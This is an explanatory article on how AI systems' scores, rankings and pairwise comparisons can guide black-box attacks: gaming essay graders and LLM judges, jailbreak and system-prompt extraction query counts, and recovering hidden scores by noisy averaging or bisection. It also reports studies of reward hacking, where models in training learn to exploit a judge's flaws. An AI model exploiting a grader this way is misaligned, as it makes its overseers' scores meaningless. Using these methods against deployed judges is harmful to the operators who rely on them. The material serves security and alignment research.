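# Rankings, Scores and Comparisons as Feedback for Attacks on AI Systems

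## How an AI system's comparisons can guide an attack on it

Many AI systems compare or grade inputs. Some mark essays, some pick the better of two chatbot replies, and some decide whether to block a message. From each answer, the sender can also learn whether the last change to the input moved the result in the desired direction. A person who can send many inputs can use those answers to guide a search for an attack on the system.

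Security engineers call a system whose answers can guide an attack an oracle, a term from cryptography. In a padding oracle attack, a server reveals only whether the filler in an encrypted message is well formed. An attacker can recover the text by sending many altered versions of the message and noting the server's response to each. The same kind of search works on image classifiers, language models and models that grade other models' work.

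### An essay and its grader

Suppose an essay contest uses an automated grader that compares two drafts and picks the one it judges better. A contestant submits her draft alongside a copy with one change, keeps whichever version the grader picks, and repeats the process with another change. Early on, most of the winning changes are real improvements, such as fixing spelling mistakes or clarifying a muddled paragraph. After fifty rounds, the easy improvements have run out, but the grader still has to pick a draft and may now choose based on length or showy vocabulary. The contestant doesn't need to know which of these it favors for her drafts to keep winning, even as the essay stops improving or gets worse.

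*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this in one line, for graders that are themselves language models:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Someone who sees only the total of true quality and bias cannot tell which of the two a change has raised. Reward hacking occurs when the search raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

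In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both author and judge to revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. Three human annotators graded every draft on the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, now a very old model, the judge's grades rose well above the human grades and stayed there, while the human grades dropped in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap. A fresh copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave grades close to the human ones, so the inflation seems to have come largely from the conversation that author and judge shared, and less from anything in the essays that would fool the same model without that conversation.

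A newer test, *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed 984 papers submitted to a review system for computational linguistics, and a second copy made cosmetic edits in response, for ten rounds. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. In a control that re-scored unedited papers, 27% rose and 28% fell, so the edits had some effect, but most of the movement was noise. The editing model did no better when it was allowed to fabricate results, perhaps because invented methods made the papers inconsistent.

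Both experiments kept edits even when they lowered the score. A contestant who discarded those edits would search more selectively, but with a grader this noisy, some of the edits she kept would have scored higher only by chance.

### The loop

An attack oracle is any system whose answers an attacker uses to decide what to try next. A query is one input sent to the system, together with the answer it returns. The search has four steps:

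1. Propose a change to the best candidate so far.
2. Query the system with the changed candidate, alone or next to the old one.
3. Read the answer.
4. Keep the change if the answer looks like an improvement, discard it if not, and go back to the start.

When the changes are small and random, this method is called hill climbing. A language model can also propose changes based on the earlier results.

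The loop requires very little access to the model. The attacker usually has black-box access, meaning she can send queries and read answers but cannot see the model's parameters or its gradients, the derivatives she could use to calculate which way to change the input. She has to find a good direction by trial instead, using the oracle's answers in place of the gradient. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they go through interfaces that are open for normal use. For classifiers, NIST notes, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

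### Kinds of answer

Systems differ in what they give back. The essay grader could return any of these:

| Kind of answer | What the system returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | An exact number for one candidate | Draft B gets 71.38 out of 100 |
| Rounded score | A number cut to a few steps | Draft B gets 70, to the nearest ten |
| Ranking | An order for several candidates, without numbers | C first, then A, then B |
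| Pairwise comparison | The better of two candidates | B beats A |
| Best-of-n choice | The top candidate among n, with the order of the rest withheld | C wins out of five drafts |
| Pass/fail answer | One of two values | B meets the entry standard |

In Hatzel and colleagues' experiment, papers received scores from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, so an edit worth a tenth of a point would usually have left the score unchanged. A pairwise comparison carries at most one bit of information, as Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) point out in *Feedback Descent*, while a full score can carry many more. NIST similarly divides black-box attacks on classifiers into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. Rankings, comparisons and best-of-n choices fall somewhere between the two.

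Two kinds of model give most of these answers. One is the judge, a language model that grades or compares answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function from a set of samples and a context (instructions, criteria, examples) to an evaluation. Given one sample, the judge assesses it in absolute terms. Given two, it compares them, and given more, it ranks them or just selects the best. Judges are appealing largely because users can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt, without retraining the model. According to earlier work cited in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges are more swayed by superficial traits such as length and tone when they compare answers, and more easily misled by answers built to deceive when they score them one at a time.

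A reward model is a narrower tool. Its developers show people pairs of outputs, record which one they prefer, and train the model to predict those preferences. The model usually gives each output a single number, the reward r. In the standard form, the predicted chance that people prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal rewards mean even odds and a two-point lead for A means about an 88% chance. The developers then train a chatbot to produce outputs with a high reward. The quality of the comparisons limits how accurate the rewards can be, and the model gives rewards even to outputs unlike any that people compared.

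### When an answer helps an attacker

An AI system's comparisons can guide an attack on it only if the attacker can choose the candidates, can ask again, and gets answers that correlate with what they want. Real systems break each of these conditions, some by design and some by accident.

In the national projects run by No More Marking, a company that assesses school writing in England and Wales, an attacker cannot choose which texts are compared. The company sets the task and the schedule, all the schools write at the same time, and each pupil submits one piece. Human and AI judges look at two pieces at a time and decide which is better, and the company turns their decisions into a rank order and scaled scores. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports that the AI judges agree with human judges 82–83% of the time, while two humans agree about 85% of the time.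 Christodoulou, the company's director of education, has tried to think like an attacker and sees no systematic way to game the judges. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, since she looked for a trick by hand and did not run a search. The format of the national projects protects them whether or not such a trick exists. The company also sells custom tasks, where a school picks its own subject and date, and there the protection would depend more on the judges.

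An attacker can't use repeated queries to improve an input if the system answers only once, after the input is final. For example, a conference's reviewing model might read each paper a single time, so the author learns the score too late to edit the paper. This limit holds only if the author has no copy of the reviewer. In Hatzel and colleagues' setup, the author had the same model with the same prompt and could run all ten rounds before submitting. Hatzel and colleagues did not test what happens when the author's copy differs from the real reviewer. NIST describes the general version of this workaround, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, develops the attack on it and then uses that attack on the real target.

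Feedback that correlates only weakly with an attack's progress can still guide it, since errors tend to average out over many queries, but the correlation can also vanish. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had a vision model rate its own confidence from 1 to 100. It answered almost only 0, 5 or 95, which hid small improvements, although comparisons from the same model did track progress. A defender can also break the correlation deliberately. *D-Judge* (2026) rewrites a chatbot's replies, keeping their meaning, so that an attacker's judge evaluates them wrongly. In one test, the share of jailbreak attempts (attempts to get a model past its safety rules) that counted as successful fell from 72.2% to 17.0%.

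### Three adversaries

An outside attacker wants a model to misbehave, for example by answering a request it should refuse or by misreading an image. Scores help this attacker only as hints, so they must correlate with how close an attempt came to succeeding. This condition is hard to meet because a refusal looks much the same whether the attempt came close or not. Some attackers therefore use their own judge to grade the target's replies, and some, like Zhang and colleagues, get the target itself to compare two attack inputs.

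A contestant graded by an AI judge wants a high grade, so the judge's output directly measures her progress. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) formalizes this attack. The attacker has black-box access to a judge, can make a limited number of queries, and can change an answer's style but not its meaning. The attack succeeds if the restyled answer scores strictly higher than the original. Such an attacker has plenty of stylistic features to exploit. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, describes a Cambridge-led study in which three recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google graded 761 undergraduate essays. Longer texts, wider vocabulary and more complex sentences tended to earn higher marks, and the marks matched the examiners' degree class only about half the time.

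People used automated graders' scores to game them before language models did the grading. In 2020, the child of a history professor in California got 50 out of 100 for a short answer on the learning platform Edgenuity, seconds after submitting it. According to The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, the professor found by trial and error that the software rewarded keywords. Two sentences plus many relevant terms then earned full marks. The software was crude, but the family met every condition for this kind of attack, since they wrote the answers, could try again, and saw the score they wanted to raise.

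The remaining adversary is a model in training, and no one has to intend the attack. The model produces several answers to a problem, a judge or reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is the same loop, with the parameter update as the "keep" step. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines which of a judge's flaws such a model learns to exploit first. The paper concludes that this depends on how often the model already produces a pattern, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Across 36 training runs with seven judges, a pattern took hold in 12, and in each of those the first to do so had the highest product. The pattern the judge wrongly accepted most often came first in only six of the 12.

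Lyu and colleagues planted these patterns beforehand through fine-tuning, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from their small base model showed any of the 14 patterns they tracked. Where they planted nothing, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. A model under this kind of training has to find a flaw by chance before it can exploit it, whereas a human contestant can search for one deliberately, as can software that rewrites text in response to a judge's scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser of this kind that wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of the judge's preferred terms, which raised the scores but added no content.

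### Why operators keep answering

Withholding the answers would stop the attacks, but it would also end the service. Lee and colleagues use the four-step loop for legitimate work. A language model proposes a new version of a drawing, a prompt or a molecule, an evaluator compares it with the current best and adds a written comment, and the loop keeps the better version. On a drug discovery benchmark, their search found molecules that scored above the 99.9th percentile of a database of more than 260,000 compounds.

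Evaluators and developers rely on the same outputs. Pairwise answers are central to collecting preferences for alignment, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), and single scores matter for reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students. One component often does several of these jobs. The judge in *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, returns either separate scores or a strict ranking. It is mainly meant for evaluation reports, but the documentation recommends the ranking as the better training signal, and the same advantage would help a contestant.

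An operator who looks only at the traffic will have trouble telling an attack on a judge from work like Lee and colleagues' molecule search. Both appear as a long run of similar inputs, many of them small edits of the last winner.

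## How much one answer tells an attacker

The number of queries an attacker needs depends partly on how much they learn from each answer. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Twenty yes/no answers can therefore pick out one possibility from about a million, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. An answer that can take m values carries at most log₂ m bits.

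### The ceiling for each kind of answer

For n candidates, a best-of-n choice has n possible values and a full ranking has n! (that is, n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Their ceilings are therefore log₂ n and log₂ n! bits, which are far apart even for eight candidates:

| Kind of answer | Possible values | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 bit |
| Best-of-n choice, n = 8 | 8 | 3 bits |
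| Grade on a 9-point scale | 9 | 3.2 bits |
| Score from 0 to 100 with two decimals | 10,001 | 13.3 bits |
| Full ranking, n = 8 | 40,320 | 15.3 bits |

The 9-point grade matches the half-point scale in Hatzel and colleagues' experiment. The ranking has the highest ceiling in the table, but the attacker has to supply eight candidates to get it, so it gives at most 1.9 bits per candidate. Eight separate 9-point grades could carry up to 25.4 bits, so an operator who replaces them with a ranking lowers the ceiling for the same eight candidates.

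Most answers carry less information than the ceiling, which they reach only if all the values are equally likely and nothing except the attacker's target affects which one comes up. Zhang and colleagues' vision model almost always gave one of three ratings out of about 100 possible, which lowers the ceiling from 6.6 bits to about 1.6. If a filter blocks 99% of an attacker's inputs, each answer carries only 0.08 bits on average, because she could have predicted nearly every block.

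Leakage also depends on what the attacker wants to know. If T is that target and Z is the answer, the leakage is their mutual information, I(Z;T), which is how much seeing Z reduces uncertainty about T on average. Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two essays. A contestant who wants to win but doesn't know this rule can learn up to one bit about it from each choice, while a teacher who wants to know which essay is better learns almost nothing from the same choices.

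### One candidate in a million

Suppose one candidate in a million gets the result an attacker wants, and the system returns only pass or fail. If she tries candidates at random, she needs a million queries on average, and about three million for a 95% chance of success. Finding the candidate takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits of information, but each answer gives her only about 0.00002 bits on average, because 999,999 answers in a million are "fail".

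Comparisons can do far better. If each one rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 are enough in principle.

Real comparisons are sometimes wrong. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others and regardless of which candidate is better, it carries at most 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty the errors leave. This maximum is the capacity of a noisy comparison. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) uses the same quantity to work out how many unreliable comparisons are needed to sort a list. At p = 0.75, h(p) is 0.81, so each comparison carries at most 0.19 bits, and the minimum number of comparisons for the one-in-a-million search rises from 20 to about 106.

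| Comparisons that are right | Bits per comparison | Minimum for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 60% | 0.029 | about 690 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | about 2,760 |

When comparisons are right only slightly more than half the time, halving their margin over 50% roughly quadruples the minimum number of queries. But comparisons that are right 55% of the time could in principle guide the search in a few thousand queries, whereas error-free pass/fail answers take a million. An attacker can therefore learn more from error-prone answers that could go either way than from accurate answers that are nearly always the same.

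These figures are lower bounds, and a real search may need many times more. To get near them, the attacker has to ask questions that split the remaining possibilities about evenly, and she can only ask about inputs she can write. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, come close to the bound in a favourable case, where the candidates are already sorted and the task is to find a threshold among them. An attacker doesn't start with a list of inputs sorted by how close they come to working. For a similar search of a sorted list, Gu and Xu's formula gives roughly 121 comparisons for a million items, 75% accuracy and a 1% chance of error, ignoring terms that matter less as the list grows.

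### Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a general formula for attacks on language models:

N = log₂(1/ε) / I

N is the smallest number of queries with which an attack can succeed, ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept, and I is the number of bits each query leaks. Halving I doubles N, and so does cutting ε from 10% to 1%.

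The tests covered seven models, all now old: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The three kinds of attack were jailbreaking, extracting the system prompt (the hidden instructions an operator gives a model), and relearning, which recovered articles that the researchers had trained a model to forget. A jailbreak counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful. The other two attacks had to recover text that scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the original.

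Each attack ran in four settings, in which the attacker saw the answer text alone, the text with logits (the model's numerical scores for possible next words or word fragments), the text with the model's visible reasoning, or all three. With the answer text alone, attacks took about a thousand queries. Adding logits cut this to about a hundred, and showing the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated that revealing either logits or reasoning added about half a bit of information per query.

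If N is inversely proportional to I, a plot of log N against log I has a slope of −1. For the adaptive attacks, which use earlier replies to choose the next query, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. The non-adaptive attack repeatedly paraphrased a request without using the replies. It needed far more queries, and its slopes ranged from −0.32 to +0.26. This contrast is good evidence that the extra information helps only attackers who use it.

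The slope is weaker evidence for the formula itself, because any other constant in place of log₂(1/ε) would give the same slope. The fit supports inverse proportion but doesn't test the numerator. The leakage figures are also estimates from trained networks. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, describes them as conservative but approximate. Kaneko and Baldwin also write that disclosure cut the median number of queries for a jailbreak from "thousands" to tens, which is odd because they stopped every attack at 2,000 queries.

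### Testing the formula

MBZUAI suggests that operators use the formula to set rate limits, reasoning that leakage per query times the number of queries limits an attacker's progress. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, already uses the formula as a benchmark. Both uses require that no attacker can do better than the formula allows, which Kaneko and Baldwin state for any target in their main theorem.

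A simple case contradicts the formula. Suppose the hidden fact is a yes or a no, both equally likely, and the system always answers truthfully. Each answer leaks one bit, and a single query reveals the fact with no chance of error. Yet the formula gives a minimum of seven queries for a 1% error rate and 20 for an error rate of one in a million.

The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors to information. After N queries, the attacker has at most N × I bits. These must cover her initial uncertainty about the target, H(T), minus the uncertainty that an error rate of ε still allows. This allowance is smaller than log₂(1/ε), and the proof goes from there to the claim that N × I must be at least log₂(1/ε). But a limit on the allowance shows only that N × I is at least H(T) − log₂(1/ε), which becomes a weaker requirement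 as ε shrinks. The version that Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has the same theorem and proof.

The theorem still fails when answers are noisy. If answers are right 75% of the time, the formula gives a minimum of about 35 queries for a 1% error rate. But Gu and Xu describe a procedure that repeats the question until one answer is far enough ahead, and it needs no more than 10 queries on average. Even a majority vote over a fixed 19 queries gets the error rate below 1%.

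For a yes/no target with even odds, the formula does hold as an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, proved that log₂(1/ε)/I independent answers are always enough to reach an error rate of ε. (Their result uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, which equals I in this case.) So 36 queries are sufficient in the example above, but not necessary. An operator who allowed 30 queries, believing that an attacker needed 35, would have no protection.

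### The standard bound and the inverse law

For a target with K equally likely values, the standard form of Fano's inequality gives:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the idea behind the bound. The attacker starts with log₂ K bits of uncertainty and must gain nearly that many bits of information to be right most of the time. The bound also covers attackers who choose each query based on earlier answers, as long as I is the most information any single query can reveal. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same argument to human comparisons chosen one after another.

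This bound depends much more on the number of possibilities than on the error rate. With a million possibilities, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% raises the minimum number of queries by about 11%, whereas it doubles the minimum in Kaneko and Baldwin's formula. For K = 2, the expression is negative and gives no useful minimum, as Scarlett and Cevher point out. A sharper version for two equally likely values is N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I. At a 1% error rate, it gives a minimum of one query if answers are truthful and five if they are right 75% of the time. Both minimums are consistent with what an attacker can achieve.

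Kaneko and Baldwin also derive the standard bound for targets with many possible values, but then replace its numerator with log₂(1/ε). This is valid when K is large enough, which at a 1% error rate means at least 211 possibilities. The resulting lower bound is correct but loose. For a million possibilities, it gives 6.6/I queries, while the standard bound gives 18.7/I. A system prompt has far more than a million possible values, so the formula's minimum is much too low for prompt extraction.

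After these corrections, the inverse law, that N grows in proportion to 1/I, still holds in a more limited form. For targets with many values, it gives a minimum number of queries, and an attacker may not be able to get near it. For two-valued targets, *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) proves that it gives the actual number, up to constant factors, when each answer is weak. For comparisons, this means that each answer is right at most about 74% of the time. If the two values are equally likely at first, the number grows as log(1/ε)/I, as in Kaneko and Baldwin's formula. If one value is much more likely at first, and the attacker wants to do only moderately better than guessing, the numerator is her initial uncertainty instead.

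### Learning a fact and finding an input

These bounds all concern an attacker who wants to learn a hidden fact. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies one such attack, in which the attacker sends ordinary messages to an assistant and infers a secret from its harmless replies. The secret stays the same throughout, and the attacker knows what kinds of secret are possible, including their length.

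A jailbreaker wants an input that works. Kaneko and Baldwin define the attacker's aim in a similar way, as getting a reply with a desired property, but their proof limits how well she can guess a fixed T. An attacker can do either without the other. If 5% of jailbreak attempts succeed, someone who ignores every reply will succeed after 20 attempts on average without having inferred anything. Someone else might prove that a filter blocks her request and still not know what would get past it.

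This also makes the measured leakage hard to interpret. In the jailbreak experiments, T is whether an attempt succeeds, which a classifier decides from the reply. The reply text therefore already determines T, so logits can't add information about it, and the extra half a bit would have to come from somewhere else. The trained estimator may find the information easier to extract from logits. Alternatively, attacks with logits may succeed more often, and a more even mix of successes and failures makes T less predictable, which leaves more to learn. In that case, the leakage and the query count would both follow from the success rate, and the slope near −1 would be weak evidence about what logits reveal.

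Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality that better fits the search for a working input. It replaces log₂ K with log₂(K/A), where K is the number of behaviors the target system might have, as far as the attacker knows, and A is the largest number of those behaviors for which any single input would work. If no input works for more than one in a million of them, an attacker using comparisons that are right 75% of the time needs at least about 99 queries for a 1% failure rate, close to the simpler estimate of 106. An attacker whose prior knowledge already provides an input that works for one in a hundred of the behaviors has less than 7 bits to find, rather than 20.

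One of the two adaptive attacks in the experiments was greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which normally uses a model's gradients to decide which tokens to change. Outsiders can't get gradients for GPT-4o mini, and Kaneko and Baldwin's appendix shows that they ran the attack without them. Their version changed a string one token at a time and kept whichever token most favoured signs of acceptance over refusal in the reply. If the system returned logits, they read this score off directly. Otherwise, they estimated it by sampling replies. The attack was therefore a trial-and-error search guided by a score, and some of the savings from logits probably came from not having to estimate that score.

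The query counts for this attack are hard to reconcile with its description. The attack tests "every candidate token" at each position, and these models have vocabularies of about 100,000 tokens or more, yet the limit was 2,000 queries. Either the attack tried only a short list of candidates, or one counted query covers many calls to the model. In the second case, an attacker facing a limit on calls would need far more calls than the reported query counts.

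## Searching by order alone and recovering hidden scores

An attacker who uses hill climbing needs to know only which of two candidates is better, not by how much.

### A search in two dimensions

Suppose a candidate consists of two numbers, x and y, and the system privately scores it as 20 − (x − 3)² − (y − 2)². The best candidate is (3, 2), with a score of 20. The attacker doesn't know the formula, the best candidate or its score. She starts at (0, 0), proposes a nearby point and asks which of the two is better.

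| Query | Current best | Proposal | Hidden scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 7 and 12 | Proposal |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 12 and 7 | Current best |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 12 and 15 | Proposal |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 15 and 19 | Proposal |
| 5 | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | 19 and 18 | Current best |

After five queries, she has reached (2, 2), one point below the maximum, without seeing any scores. She would have received the same five answers if the system had cubed every score first, because cubing doesn't change the order. An operator therefore can't slow her down by rescaling the scores.

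Exact scores could still have saved her some work. If she had known the function's general form, but not the position or height of its peak, three scores would have been enough to locate it. The score rises from 7 to 12 as x goes from 0 to 1, so the peak is at x = 3. It then rises from 12 to 15 as y goes from 0 to 1, so the peak is at y = 2. But an attacker rarely knows the form of a real judge's scoring function.

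### Estimating a direction from comparisons

On a straight slope, half of all random changes are improvements, however many dimensions there are. But with 100 dimensions, most of each change is at right angles to the best direction and doesn't affect the score. An attacker can make faster progress by combining several comparisons to estimate the best direction.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) describes a simple way to estimate a downhill direction from comparisons alone. Let f(x) be the hidden value of candidate x, where x is a list of d numbers and lower values are better. The attacker picks a small distance r and draws two random vectors, ξ₁ and ξ₂, each with d independent standard normal entries. She asks which of x + rξ₁ and x + rξ₂ is better. If the first wins, her estimate of the downhill direction is ξ₁ − ξ₂, and if the second wins, it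 is ξ₂ − ξ₁.

Each estimate has a small downhill part and a large sideways part. When she averages many estimates, the sideways parts tend to cancel, while the downhill parts add up. Tang and colleagues prove that the average estimate, v, satisfies:

⟨−∇f(x), v⟩ ≥ ‖∇f(x)‖ − C·r·L

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, which points uphill, and its length ‖∇f(x)‖ is the steepness of the slope. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. L limits how quickly the slope can change, and C depends only on d. If r is small enough, the right-hand side is positive wherever the function isn't almost flat, so the average estimate points downhill there.

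In practice, r can't be too small either, because the judge must be able to tell the two candidates apart. For human judges, Tang and colleagues recommend using the smallest r that still produces a noticeable difference. The same applies to a model that rounds its scores before comparing them.

### Learning more from a ranking

Tang and colleagues define an (m, k)-ranking oracle as a system that takes m candidates and returns the best k in order. A pairwise comparison is the case (2, 1), a best-of-n choice is (n, 1), and a full ranking of m candidates is (m, m). The attacker converts the ranking into all the pairwise comparisons it implies and averages the estimates from each. A full ranking of 10 candidates implies 45 comparisons, and a best-of-10 choice implies nine.

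These comparisons overlap, so they are worth less than the same number of separate ones. For a straight slope in 100 dimensions, it is possible to calculate roughly what share of each step's length goes in the best direction:

| Feedback | Share of the step in the best direction |
|---|---|
| Exact scores for 10 candidates | 29% |
| Full ranking of 10 candidates | 27% |
| Five separate pairwise comparisons | 18% |
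| Best-of-10 choice | 16% |
| One pairwise comparison | 8% |

In the first row, the attacker weights each random change by its score, and the other rows use Tang and colleagues' estimator. Using the ranking instead of the scores loses very little, because a change's place among 10 random changes gives a good idea of its score. By the same calculation, the ranking is as useful as about 12 separate comparisons, and the best-of-10 choice is as useful as about four.

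Tang and colleagues tested their method on two standard functions with 100 dimensions, one shaped like a round bowl and the other like a long curved valley. Every method had 15 queries per step, counting each candidate as one query. Methods that estimate a direction used five of the 15 to set how far to move. Over 10 runs, the ranking method did about as well as one that used exact scores, and better than one that used pairwise comparisons. It also performed similarly to the score-based method on three simulated robot control tasks, where both received feedback on five candidates at a time.

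They also found that fully ranking 10 candidates worked better than picking the best of 100. The ranking also comes out ahead in the calculation behind the table, at 27% against 25% for the best-of-100 choice. Adding candidates to a best-of-n choice helps only a little if the attacker never learns the order of the losers.

The attacker can use a best-of-n choice to decide how far to move. She submits the current candidate along with several others at different distances in the estimated direction, and moves to the winner. If the current candidate wins, none of those steps would have helped, which is a sign that progress has stalled.

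Rankings and scores nearly tied, but the score-based method used scores only to estimate a slope. An attacker who also models the function's shape might gain more from them, as in the two-dimensional example. Tang and colleagues also tuned each method's settings by trying many combinations, which a real attacker would need extra queries to do.

### How many queries order costs

Tang and colleagues' theory assumes that f is smooth, with continuous second derivatives and a slope that changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that its values never fall below some minimum. Under these assumptions, the flattest point found in T steps has, on average, a slope of at most about √(d/T), ignoring constants. Halving that limit takes four times as many steps. A flat point may be a local dip rather than the best candidate overall.

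Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithms*, gives query counts for a search that ranks N random changes, then moves towards the best quarter and away from the worst quarter. For bowl-shaped functions, the counts are as follows, ignoring constant factors:

Scores: (dL/μ) × log(1/τ)

Rankings: (dL/μ) × log(1/τ) × [log(dL/(με)) + log log(1/τ)]

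As before, d is the number of dimensions and L is the limit on how quickly the slope changes. The bowl's minimum curvature is μ, so L/μ is large for a long, narrow bowl. The search may end at most τ above the minimum, and ε is the chance that the ranking method fails. The score-based count comes from earlier work by other researchers and holds on average rather than with a stated probability.

Ye describes the two counts as almost the same. They grow in almost the same way, but the extra factor is about 13 with 100 dimensions, L/μ = 10, ε = 1% and τ = 0.001. The unknown constants could make the real ratio higher or lower.

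A second paper (Ye, 2025), whose almost identical title ends in *Stochastic Smooth Functions*, covers noisy functions. It reports that rankings match the best-known counts for scores, again ignoring constants. However, the result assumes that all the candidates in a ranking share the same random disturbance, as when one examiner, who may be strict or lenient that day, marks the whole batch. It doesn't cover a judge that makes separate errors about each candidate.

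Both proofs rely on the false claim that every change in the best quarter very likely goes at least two standard deviations downhill. Only about 2.3% of draws from a normal distribution go that far, and the cut-off for the best quarter is about 0.67 standard deviations. Using half a standard deviation instead would probably repair the noiseless proof, making the constants worse but keeping the overall form of the count.

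An attacker would have more trouble with the step length. In the noiseless theorem, Ye sets it with a formula that includes the gradient and the hidden values of f, neither of which a ranking reveals. The attacker would have to find a good step length with further queries, as in Tang and colleagues' method.

Even with these repairs, the counts would only be upper limits for particular algorithms. A better score-based search might need fewer queries, and Ye leaves that question open. Each comparison reveals at most one bit, which gives a rough minimum. Finding 100 independent numbers to one part in 1,000 takes about 1,000 bits, so an attacker who knows nothing about them in advance needs at least about 1,000 comparisons.

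### Why text is different

The smoothness assumptions fail for text because no points lie between one word and another, so there is no gradient to estimate and L has no clear meaning. A language model's judge evaluates whole sequences of tokens, and changing one token may have no effect or may reverse the verdict.

Edits to text also can't be averaged like vectors. If replacing one word helped and deleting a sentence hurt, an attacker can't combine the two results into a direction and take a longer step along it. She can still use plain hill climbing, which needs only candidates and a way to rank them, but the query counts above don't apply to it.

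Image generators are a better fit for this kind of search. Tang and colleagues ranked pictures from Stable Diffusion and used the rankings to adjust the random numbers from which the generator starts. Small changes to those numbers usually produced similar pictures, so the rankings could guide a gradual search. The examples they show gained detail after a few rounds, although they judged the improvement themselves.

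### Turning a rank into a score

An attacker can also use order to recover the hidden scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. In it, the attacker tries to make an image classifier mistake an image for something in a chosen class, while changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. In the paper's hardest setting, the classifier returns only an ordered list of its top k labels, without scores.

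They gave the target label k − 1 points for first place, k − 2 for second, and so on down to zero for last place on the list. Most small edits to the image don't change the label's rank, so they leave this score unchanged. To get a finer measure, they averaged the score over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. The closer the image is to a change in rank, the more often the noise changes the rank, so the average can show progress that a single ranking would miss.

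The method works even if the classifier shows only its top label. In that case, the attack starts with an image from the target class and gradually makes it look like the original. The average reflects how often the noisy copies keep the target label.

Ilyas and colleagues compared three levels of access, counting an attack as successful if the classifier put the altered image in the target class:

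| What the attacker sees | Attack success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The attack still worked with the scores hidden, but it needed about 230 times as many queries. The label-only result comes from 100 images, and the other two from 1,000. These query counts are now far out of date, since NIST put the typical number for recent attacks on classifiers below 1,000 queries.

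Averaging takes many noisy copies to recover a number precisely. If half of the copies keep the target label, 100 copies give an estimate with a standard error of five percentage points. Cutting that to half a point takes 10,000 copies.

### Recovering a number by bisection

An attacker who can add a known amount to one side of a comparison needs far fewer queries. Suppose the hidden gap, A's score minus B's, is between −100 and 100. If she adds an offset b to B's score, B wins whenever b is larger than the gap. She can then use bisection, or binary search, in which she always sets b to the middle of the remaining range and each answer halves that range.

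For a hidden gap of 37.42, the first five queries go as follows:

| Query | Offset added to B | Winner | Remaining range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0 to 100 |
| 2 | 50 | B | 0 to 50 |
| 3 | 25 | A | 25 to 50 |
| 4 | 37.5 | B | 25 to 37.5 |
| 5 | 31.25 | A | 31.25 to 37.5 |

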